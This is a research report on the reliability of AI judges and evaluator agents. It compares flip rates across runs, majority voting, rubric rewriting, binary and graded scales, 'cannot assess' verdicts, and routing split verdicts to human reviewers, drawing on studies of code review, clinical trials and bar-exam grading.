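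These figures don't show how accurate VeeReview is, because the two raters barely agreed (kappa 0.154). One of them marked the requirements item as matched for 20 of the 21 pull requests the project had accepted and for 1 of the 4 others, despite instructions to ignore the outcome. VeeReview was stricter than the settled labels. In 30 cases it didn't mark an item as matched when the humans had, and in 11 cases it did when they hadn't.

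Dautovi and Wu also tried to settle all four items by rules. They required the rules to agree with 2,405 stored verdicts at least 85% of the time, but on system design the rules agreed only 39.6% of the time. The rules were better at detecting tests than design decisions, and treated any edited configuration file as a decision about the whole system. Still, the judge would also have failed this requirement, since two of its runs agreed with each other only 61% to 74% of the time on the judged items.

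Rules can also miss whole types of fault, and rerunning them would not reveal this. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted 300 faults of six types in records of a simulated customer-support agent. Eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. One of the missed types was an invented promise in the agent's final reply, which none of the rules examined. Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule for the other missed type, in which the agent looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. The new rule caught all 50 of these faults and flagged no fault-free records. But when an AI model played the agent, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the first eight rules had passed.

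### Why three votes changed so little

Dautovi and Wu tested whether a majority vote over three runs would make VeeReview's verdicts steadier. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 21.1% to 17.6%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this drop from zero. Voting on the whole collection would have taken about 37 hours of computing, so they decided against it.

We would expect a small drop if many items are close to evenly balanced. If a single run passes an item with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The majority formula from the introduction gives the probability that three votes produce a PASS, and substituting that probability for p gives the probability that two majority verdicts disagree.

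| Chance that one run passes the item | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of 3 disagree | Two majorities of 15 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Majority voting works well on items whose verdicts were already fairly steady. If an item has exactly a 0.5 probability of passing on each run, the majority verdict is as random as a single run's, however many votes there are.

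VeeReview's change rate was 21.1% before voting and 17.6% after, which fits a mixture of steady and unsteady items better than a set of equally unsteady ones. If all the items had been equally unsteady, each run would have given the usual verdict 88% of the time, and three votes would have reduced the change rate to about 8%. If, for example, just over half the items never changed and the others got their usual verdict in 68% of runs, the rates would be about 21% before voting and 18% after. This calculation assumes only two possible verdicts per item, and the small sample makes it a rough guide.

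Balanced items can need many votes. On the 15 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with a flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 votes for the majority to have a 90% chance of matching the verdict of all 50 runs. On the hardest questions, even 50 votes weren't enough for a 95% chance. The paper recommends 10 to 20 votes when a reliable verdict matters, which would take 10 to 20 hours of running time per project for an agent that spends an hour on each grading.

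In Mohammadi's test, taking a majority vote across three runs did not measurably improve accuracy, but it raised the time per record from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. No run detected 32 of these, and for the other 10, one run detected the promise but the other two outvoted it.

### A judge that almost never changed its verdict

Verdicts were far steadier in *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on software work, including answering questions about a large codebase. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to such questions five times each. Of the 510 checklist items, all but about four (99.2%) got the same verdict in all five runs. The average kappa between runs was 0.983, so the agreement wasn't just the result of one verdict being much more common than the other.

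Raghavendra and colleagues credit the design of their checklists for the agreement between judges. Each item is meant to be atomic (it checks one thing) and self-contained (the judge can grade it without the other items). For instance, one item requires the answer to report what happens when the system cancels a task halfway through. Three experts reviewed every checklist, and the researchers removed items that at least two of the experts considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous.

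The two studies differ in much more than wording, so we can't conclude that VeeReview's judge would have been just as steady with better items.

| | VeeReview | SWE Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen3 32B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Work graded | Code changes | Written answers to questions about code |
| What the judge decides | Whether design work and a suitable check are both present | Whether the answer contains a particular point |
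| Items | The same four for every pull request | A separate list for each question |
| Possible verdicts | Five | Yes or no |
| Repeat test | 19 pull requests, three runs | 30 answers, five runs |

The number of items per prompt may also differ. VeeReview's judge grades all its items in one long response, so an early difference in wording can affect every later verdict. The grading prompt that Raghavendra and colleagues published contains a single item, but it is for another type of task.

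Some SWE Atlas items also require judgement. One requires that the answer "explains why the observed output supports the claimed behavior", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as an explanation. A stronger model may make that decision the same way each time. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to reword the items while keeping the judge and the graded work the same.

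SWE Atlas also has better evidence that its verdicts are correct. On 200 items from all its task types, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.88. Three other judges agreed less well with one another, at kappas between 0.74 and 0.84, so even here using a different judge would have changed more verdicts than rerunning the same one.

### Clinical trials graded twice

Neither study involved grading research. In medicine, however, reviewers have long graded clinical trials against a checklist, and in several studies AI models have done this twice. The checklist is a risk-of-bias tool, which helps reviewers judge whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its results. The current version from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, is called RoB 2. A reviewer uses judgement to answer questions about five aspects of the trial, called domains,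 and a decision tree then applies rules to turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) wrote these decision trees into a prompt for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The model graded 29 trials twice, each time in a new conversation that included the full article. Lai and colleagues combined "some concerns" and "high risk" into one category, so a change between those two doesn't appear in their figures. The counts of identical ratings below are calculated from their published results. Accuracy means agreement with the published Cochrane ratings.

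| Domain | Same rating in both runs | Kappa between runs | Accuracy, first and second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 27 of 29 | 0.86 | 62%, 62% |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 23 of 29 | 0.39 | 69%, 83% |
| Missing outcome data | 24 of 29 | 0.56 | 79%, 76% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 28 of 29 | 0.84 | 86%, 90% |
| Selection of the reported results | 27 of 29 | 0.85 | 69%, 69% |

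Seventeen of the 29 trials kept the same rating in all five domains. In the least steady domain, departures from the intended treatment, the model first has to decide whether the trial measures the effect of being assigned a treatment or of following it, and this determines which questions come next. A fixed decision tree turns the answers into a rating, so the rating can change if the answers do. Lai and colleagues suggest that unclear reporting leads to errors at the first step, which carry through the rest of the assessment.

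The randomisation domain had the highest kappa but the lowest accuracy. The model often answered "some concerns" when an article lacked a term such as "allocation concealment", whereas human reviewers inferred a low risk from other phrases, such as "centralized randomization". The model was in effect applying a keyword rule, which, like VeeReview's rule about file names, gave repeatable verdicts that were often wrong.

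With only 29 trials, some of the differences between domains could be due to chance. An older study, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), used a modified version of an earlier Cochrane tool and had two models each grade 30 trials twice. One model gave the same rating both times in 84.0% of cases and the other in 87.3%, but both were less consistent on the two domains about randomisation, which Lai and colleagues found to be among the steadiest. Which domain is least steady may therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the version of the tool.

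The largest and least encouraging of these studies is *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered test of four models from early 2025 on 200 trials. A second researcher repeated every assessment from a new account. On the 100 trials graded with the older tool, RoB 1, the kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, depending on the model. On the other 100, graded with RoB 2, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.52.

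Trained human reviewers also struggle to apply RoB 2 consistently, typically reaching a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with one another, according to Nyrhi and colleagues. The lower repeat agreement on RoB 2 may therefore come from the tool, but it could also come from the trials, because the two sets had different sources. Agreement with the published human ratings was lower than agreement between runs, at 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 and 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2.

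The models in these studies read published articles through a chat interface and could not rerun an analysis. An evaluator agent with the trial's data and code could check some answers directly, but it would still have to judge, for example, whether a departure from the planned treatment was serious enough to matter.

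## Rewriting contested items: a preregistered test with five judges

If verdicts change because a checklist item is unclear, clarifying the item should make them more consistent. Han and Kim tested a related idea in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They looked for the parts of a rubric that AI judges applied differently, had a model rewrite those parts, and measured whether the judges then agreed more with one another and with humans. They preregistered the test by fixing their hypotheses and analysis in a version-controlled protocol before it began.

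The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google. All were single-call judges. They graded three collections that already had human ratings, none of which contained research. SummEval contains news summaries, scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities such as coherence. HealthBench contains chatbot replies to medical questions, marked as meeting a criterion or not. USR Topical-Chat contains conversational replies, scored on six qualities.

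### Contested requirements and a control

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics into single requirements but left HealthBench's 34 criteria unchanged. This gave 75 requirements. On a fifth of the material, each judge marked every requirement as passed, failed or not applicable, with a short reason. Five judges form ten pairs, and Han and Kim ranked the requirements by how many pairs disagreed. If three judges pass a text and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.

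For each quality, an editor rewrote the most contested requirements, up to five and never more than half, for a total of 23. The editor rewrote each requirement once, after seeing the texts on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons. Some rewrites also came with examples of texts that all five judges had passed or failed. The editor never saw the human ratings.

As a control, the editor rewrote another 23 requirements, picked at random from the rest. Earlier research had found that almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement, so a rise after rewriting the contested requirements could have come simply from a longer rubric with examples in it. The control rubric was also longer, and 16 of its 23 rewrites had examples, compared with 12 of the 23 contested ones. If the judges agree with each other more when the contested requirements are rewritten than when the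 control ones are, the choice of requirements probably matters. The control is imperfect because judges probably disagreed less about its requirements, which left the editor with less to work from.

Han and Kim then graded the other four-fifths of the material. The table shows how agreement changed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. Each collection has its own measure of agreement with humans, so those figures can't be compared across rows.

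| Collection | Between judges, against the original rubric | Between judges, against the control | With humans, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

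On SummEval, rewriting the contested requirements raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other requirements as a control left it almost unchanged at 0.572. The test detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts.

The other two collections, USR and HealthBench, showed no effect that met the study's requirements. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05, and the rise on USR was smaller. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench could be due to chance after correcting for nine comparisons. On HealthBench, the editor had rewritten only 5 of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the graded cases, and none came with examples. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities. Han and Kim can't tell which of these possible reasons mattered.

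### How judges can agree on the wrong reading

The editor knew where the judges disagreed, but not how the human raters had understood the requirement. In the sarcasm project from the introduction, suppose three judges accept a log file as a justification and two require a sentence in the paper. The editor rewrites the item as "the paper states a reason for every choice that affects the results", and all five judges now fail the project. The share of judge pairs that agree rises from 40% to 100%, but if the checklist's author meant logs to count, the three judges who were right are now wrong.

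SummEval's results are compatible with this but don't prove it. Some rewrites may have moved the judges towards the experts and others away, or the experts may have differed from the judges for reasons unrelated to the wording. On all three collections, agreement with humans was slightly lower after rewriting the contested requirements than after rewriting the control ones, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear requirements, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those requirements should mean.

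Judges can interpret a rubric the same way even when nobody has rewritten it. Rao and Callison-Burch compared rubric judges and found that the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven collections with graded scales. On one set of chatbot answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and humans.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment on rules for AI behaviour, in which a panel of AI models decided whether behaviour in 5,000 scenarios complied with written principles. The models became more consistent when the researchers revised ambiguous principles, and also when they left the text alone and told the models how to interpret it, much as courts follow conventions for reading statutes. The experiment leaves the same question open, because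 consistency across the panel doesn't show that the models settled on the intended meaning.

Rewriting criteria can also reduce AI judges' agreement with humans. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI judges with nine human experts on 303 reports that AI agents had written in answer to research questions. It measured agreement by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Agreement was 0.01 to 0.04 higher when the criteria included a few short examples than when they didn't. It fell by 0.15 to 0.22 when a model expanded the criteria with further qualifiers and examples.

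Han and Kim saw no such damage when their editor rewrote whole rubrics in one pass, and agreement with humans changed by less than 0.01. Their editor was instructed not to add new requirements, which may explain the difference.

### Whether each judge became steadier

The results so far cover disagreement between judges, but this report is about one judge changing its own verdict. Han and Kim also had judges grade part of the material three times with both the original and the rewritten rubrics. The table gives the flip rate, which here means the share of pairs of runs in which the same judge gave different scores.

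| Judge | SummEval: original, rewritten | HealthBench: original, rewritten | USR: original, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6%, 11.3% | 3.3%, 2.9% | 3.9%, 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2%, 9.2% | 2.1%, 1.6% | 3.3%, 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2%, 1.3% | 0%, 0% | 0.2%, 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6%, 21.4% | 8.6%, 9.9% | 13.5%, 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2%, 5.1% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 7.4%, 7.4% |

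On SummEval, rewriting the contested items halved the flip rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and slightly lowered that of GPT-6 Luna, but raised the rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The average over the five judges fell only from 10.4% to 9.7%. The clearer wording made the judges agree more with each other, but it did not reliably make each judge more consistent from run to run.

One possible explanation is that the two small models interpreted the vague requirements inconsistently, and the new wording gave them a consistent interpretation. The larger Claude models may already have had one, which the rewrite may have replaced with several explicit conditions, some of them borderline. Longer reasoning can't explain both increases, because Sonnet 5.5 gave its scores without reasoning first.

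Chance is also a plausible explanation for the increases for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which amount to just over 20 more flipped pairs each. The sample sizes imply that the SummEval repeats covered summaries of only four news articles, with about 770 pairs of runs per judge. Han and Kim didn't repeat the grading with the control rubric. The rewritten rubric presented the requirements as a list, unlike the original, so that change of layout could also have affected the flip rates. Adding the control would be cheap, since all 129,770 gradings in the main test cost about $237.

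Rewriting an item can make judges agree more with one another even as each becomes less consistent from run to run. Suppose one judge passes a text in every run and another fails it in every run, so each is fully consistent but they never agree. After the item is rewritten, each passes the text in 80% of runs. They then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but two runs of the same judge differ 32% of the time.

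On HealthBench, by contrast, no judge's flip rate exceeded 10%, but alpha between the judges was only 0.375 with the original rubric. Most of their disagreements must therefore have persisted from run to run, and rerunning a single judge would not have revealed them.

A judge can make mistakes that repeated runs may not expose. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does *not* ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that a reply failed because it asked follow-up questions, then reported the criterion as met. Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero and almost never changed its scores, so it would probably have repeated the mistake. A judge could make the same kind of mistake on the two MechEvalAgent items that describe a fault.

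Han and Kim rewrote the requirements on which different judges disagreed. A more direct test would be to rewrite those on which a single judge changed its verdict between runs, and then check whether that judge gave more consistent verdicts.

### Three examiners and a gap in the grading rules

An unclear rule can also make graders disagree with each other even when each grader is consistent, as in the Thai bar-exam study mentioned earlier. In that study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers. Every grader received the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

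The rules combine the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify how to score an answer that reaches the correct conclusion without citing the legal provision that decides the case, as three of the answers did. The table shows the scores from the three examiners and the three AI judges that the researchers studied most closely.

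| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

All six noticed the missing provision in the first answer. Examiner A considered the omission decisive, while B and C gave credit for equivalent reasoning that didn't name the provision. Alpha for the examiners was 0.36 over all 15 answers, but 0.73 without these three. For the three AI judges, it was 0.77 over all 15 and 0.79 without the three.

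Most of the 26 AI models gave scores close to those of examiners B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A, averaging 2.33 on the three answers, though it gave one of them 5.5. The AI judges agreed closely with one another because they shared a preference for one of two defensible readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles a contested term on a single meaning.

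Akarajaradwong and colleagues had each of the three AI judges in the table regrade the 15 answers three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost identical scores each time, with an alpha of 0.998. The alpha was 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. An AI judge's score for an answer typically varied by less than half a point between gradings, whereas examiner A scored the contested answers 4 to 7 points lower than the other two examiners did. The examiners didn't grade anything twice, but A was strict on all three contested answers, and B and C were generous on all three.

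The ambiguity therefore caused a large, stable disagreement between graders, but each AI judge's verdicts changed little from run to run. Rerunning Claude 4.6 Opus to look for unclear rules would not have revealed this one. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners wouldn't have helped either, because this favours judges that share the majority's reading. The evidence comes from only three answers to one question, but it shows that an unclear item doesn't always make a judge's verdict change between runs.

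### PASS or FAIL, or something in between

The bar-exam scores also show how a small difference in score can flip a two-way verdict in a borderline case. If 6 were the pass mark, the half-point difference between 5.5 and 6 would change the verdict from FAIL to PASS. On a graded scale, it would be only a small change.

Many checklists nevertheless use only two verdicts. Bai and colleagues chose a PASS or FAIL checklist for MechEvalAgent because they expected it to reduce subjectivity and make results easier to combine. *ResearchRubrics* seems to support this choice. Its judges could call a criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and their macro F1 against the experts was between 0.53 and 0.57. When Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", macro F1 rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping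 to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

Merging two levels would produce much of that rise whatever the judges did, because it removes every disagreement between those levels and makes chance agreement more likely. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The researchers also merged the verdicts afterwards, so the judges never answered a plain yes-or-no question.

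This matters for stability, which *ResearchRubrics* didn't test with repeated runs. Suppose a judge calls a criterion "partially satisfied" in every run. Merging the levels then gives FAIL every time. If the same judge, with the same view of the evidence, has to choose between PASS and FAIL, it may choose PASS in half the runs, and three runs would then all agree only 25% of the time.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, lists such forced judgements among the weaknesses of AI judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) describes the same problem in human ratings. Two people may both consider Yes and No reasonable, yet give different answers because the form accepts only one. The paper proposes adding a "Maybe" option or letting raters select every answer they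 consider reasonable.

Adding levels to a grading scale doesn't guarantee steadier verdicts, because each boundary between levels is another place where a verdict can change. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each chatbot answer ten times with some randomness, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Han and Kim's five judges all changed their scores more often on SummEval's five-point scale than on HealthBench's two verdicts, though the work they graded also differed.

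Judges may also not use all the levels they have. Claude Haiku 4.5 could score the bar-exam answers in half-points on a ten-point scale, but it gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect grading them PASS or FAIL.

A graded scale can show when a wrong verdict was close to the right one. In tests of *Autorubric* on 100 invented chatbot conversations, the judge matched the reference label exactly on only 38 to 58% of verdicts for the four criteria with ordered levels, but it was within one level on 85 to 93%. It matched on 87% for the single criterion with two possible verdicts, where every error is a complete reversal. With only one such criterion, the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better in general.

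To find out which format gives steadier verdicts, researchers would have to ask the same judge about the same items several times in each format. The answer probably depends on the item. If the evidence on whether a design choice is justified is usually mixed, a middle level gives the judge an option it can choose consistently. An item such as "the folder contains a plan file" doesn't need a middle level.

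### A verdict of "cannot assess"

A middle level is for evidence that points both ways. Sometimes the evidence is missing instead, for example because a log file is corrupted or the agent can't install the software it needs. For the version of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run code, "cannot assess" would have been a better verdict on generalizability than FAIL.

*Autorubric* includes this verdict. Under its standard instructions, the judge should use it rarely, for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and not when it can make a reasonable inference. The user decides whether an item with this verdict is left out of the score, earns no credit, earns partial credit or counts as failed.

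Whether the "cannot assess" option makes verdicts steadier depends on how consistently the agent uses it. Suppose an agent that lacks the evidence for an item says "cannot assess" with probability u and otherwise chooses PASS or FAIL with equal probability. Three independent runs then all agree with probability u³ + 2((1 − u)/2)³.

| How often the agent says "cannot assess" | Three runs give the same verdict |
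|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| In a quarter of runs | 12% |
| In half of runs | 16% |
| In nine runs out of ten | 73% |
| Always | 100% |

A third verdict that the agent uses only occasionally makes its grading less consistent, because it gives runs another way to differ. A precise condition, such as "use this verdict if the script doesn't run after three attempts", would probably help more than telling the agent to use it rarely.

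How the software counts verdicts also affects how stable they appear. If the agent returns "cannot assess" in half the runs and the software converts this to FAIL, three runs agree 44% of the time instead of 16%. This higher agreement doesn't mean the agent is more certain, and a reader who sees only PASS and FAIL can't tell a fault from missing evidence.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier research on question answering in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of declining when they lacked enough information, while small models sometimes declined even when they had enough. The paper uses two figures to describe a system that can decline: the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases. With the error rate alone, an agent could look accurate simply by declining every difficult item.

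The software around a judge can also produce this verdict by itself. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), AI judges decided whether passages supported a claim, and automatic rules could change the result to "not enough information", for instance when a judge's answer contradicted itself. Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In 27 cases, a judge's overall verdict conflicted with its own reading of every passage, and following those readings would have given the correct label in 19 of those cases. In the final results, this looked like a judge that declined too often. The researchers found the cause only when they recorded each verdict before and after the rules were applied.

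## Sending split verdicts to human reviewers: what the tests found

When an agent answers "cannot assess", a person has to take over. Bai and colleagues suggested that a person should also step in when the verdict is split. Under this rule, the agent grades a project several times, the team accepts every verdict that is the same in all the runs, and a person decides the rest.

Sending split verdicts to human reviewers helps only if those verdicts are wrong more often than unanimous ones and a person can give a better answer. Suppose an agent grades 1,000 items and 100 of them get split verdicts. Its majority verdict is wrong on 30% of the split items and 5% of the unanimous ones. A person who checks the 100 split items finds 30 errors, about four times the 7 or 8 they would expect to find in 100 items picked at random. However, 45 errors remain among the 900 unanimous verdicts, which nobody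 checked.

### Evidence that split verdicts are less accurate

The most direct measurement comes from text classification. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), GPT-4 labelled the same texts repeatedly with some deliberate randomness. It gave 85.1% of the texts the same label every time, and its accuracy on these was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the others. The gap appeared both for texts that belonged in a category and for texts that didn't. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) recommends using a score for this kind of consistency to choose which labels humans should check.

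Even with a gap this large, reviewers who check only the inconsistent labels would miss most errors. If the consistent labels were right 90% of the time, for example, the inconsistent ones would be right 70.6% of the time. Checking every inconsistent label would then find about a third of all errors.

*Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) found a similar pattern in police reports. The more often repeated classifications agreed, the more often they matched the human label. When GPT-4o found no sign of a given problem, such as homelessness, in any run, the human label was also "no" in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. If such signs are rare, though, even a poor classifier's "no" would usually be correct.

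Decision models write no text and return a probability for each permitted answer. These probabilities give a related signal because they show how close each verdict was. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two such models on seven collections with graded scales, and each model's confidence helped to tell correct verdicts from errors on six of the seven. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the two answers in 1,850 pairs. Their decision model, JEV, reversed its choice on 95 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher in only 3 of those cases.

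Li and colleagues also tested a complete system for sending doubtful verdicts to a second reviewer. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, the system sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

The saving depended on the material. The system sent the second reviewer 25% of the pairs from a general collection, but 65% from one with harder questions on mathematics, code and specialist knowledge. In a later test on two new collections, it had to send 74% to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. The second reviewer was always a stronger model, and the system chose pairs by JEV's confidence instead of by a split between runs. These results therefore support sending uncertain cases to a second reviewer, but don't show how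 well split verdicts would identify the cases a human should review.

### Errors that repeat in every run

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that repeated agreement was only a weak guide to correctness. Fifty-three course participants had OpenAI models answer each exam question 50 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and exam.

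The table gives results for graduate-level science questions. The last three rows are calculated from Ding's rounded figures.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least 80% agreement | 77% | 59% |
| Wrong among these | 48% | 28% |
| Wrong among the other answers | 65% | 62% |
| Errors found by checking all the other answers | 29% | 61% |
| Errors found by checking as many answers at random | 23% | 41% |

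For GPT-4.1, choosing answers by disagreement was barely better than choosing at random. It worked better for the smaller model, whose consistency better predicted whether its answers were correct. Both models date from 2025 and were answering questions, not grading work, so the percentages may not apply to a current evaluator agent.

A judge can also be almost perfectly consistent and still inaccurate. In Tiwari's study of chatbot answers, the proposal would have sent only 2.7% of LLaMA-3-8B's scores and 7.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's to a person. Yet both models' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B). The nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in their scores can't explain the weak correlation.

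More runs don't solve this problem, because they leave a judge's bias unchanged, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out.

A different judge may expose some of these errors. Ayyagari examined 15 pairs of AI models where one model was expected to beat the other. In 12 pairs, the expected winner stayed ahead in all ten of the main judge's runs, but in only 8 did it stay ahead under every judge that graded the pair. However, different judges often share the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96.0% of the verdicts from three other models repeated JEV's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. In Han and Kim's trial, a second judge made the same mistake as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the criterion about follow-up questions.

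Combining different methods may work better than combining similar models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether numbers in AI-written papers came from the results the papers claimed to describe. A language model accepted 102 numbers, of which 91 were correctly traced. A program that compared each number's context with the result files also accepted 52 of the 102, and 51 of those were correctly traced. Requiring both methods to accept a number was more reliable, but it left 40 of the 91 correctly traced numbers for someone else to check.

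### When the experts disagree too

When AI judges split on an item, a single human reviewer may not be able to settle it either. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges and three financial analysts graded 4,052 checklist items for research reports written by AI agents. The analysts disagreed with one another on 60.2% of the items that split the judges, compared with 16.6% of the items on which the judges were unanimous.

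The judges' disagreement was therefore a good sign that an item was difficult. But the analysts also disagreed with one another on three-fifths of those items, so a team that asked only one analyst would get an answer that another disputed. The analysts agreed on the remaining 245 items, where asking a person would probably settle the verdict.

The AI judges and the analysts were both unanimous on 2,867 items, and the two panels gave the same verdict on 98.67% of these. Across all the items, the panels' majority verdicts differed on about 388, and both panels were unanimous on only 38 of those. The published counts don't show how many of the other 350 or so were items on which the AI judges had split.

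These splits were between three different models, so they differ from the splits in Bai and colleagues' proposal. Luan and colleagues also graded some reports three times with one model, and 9.01% of 6,625 items received a split verdict. The rate was highest for items about a report's insight (10.04%) and lowest for items about following instructions (6.85%). The researchers didn't compare these repeated verdicts with the analysts' answers.

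### Separating ignorance from disagreement

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes a judge's uncertainty when experts may disagree about an item from its uncertainty when it can't predict what they would say. Asking another expert is more useful in the second case.

A three-sided die illustrates the difference. If you know the die is fair, your best prediction is that each side will come up a third of the time. You would make the same prediction if you knew nothing about the die. Ten rolls would teach you nothing new about the fair die but a lot about the unknown one.

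Lail writes the total uncertainty about the next expert's answer as

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).

Here p is the true share of experts who would choose each answer, m is the current estimate of those shares, and y is one more expert's answer. H is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The term E[H(p)] is the disagreement that remains even when the shares are known, and I(y; p) is how much we would expect to learn about the shares from one more answer.

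To calculate the terms, Lail treats the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert answers. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of experts would choose PASS, and the prediction counts as five answers, three PASS and two FAIL. If five real experts all choose FAIL, the total becomes three PASS and seven FAIL, and the estimate falls to 30%. A statistical model uses existing human answers to calculate how much weight to give the judge's predictions.

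Lail first tested the method on 500 invented dice with known biases. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die, which ranged from no information to a strong hint, and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error and at only 0.08 with the die's randomness. The estimate of the die's randomness correlated at 0.45 with its true randomness and at −0.12 with the judge's error.

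The model's stated confidence was a poor substitute. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 14.8 when the description gave a strong hint and the predictions were almost perfect. Asking an evaluator agent how sure it is may therefore be a bad way to choose items for review.

For a test with human disagreement, Lail used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The judge predicted the share of people who would choose each answer, and the method started with between 0 and 10 human labels per pair. Three rules then each chose 10% of the 3,113 pairs for more labels. Error is the total difference between the predicted and actual shares across the chosen pairs.

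| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

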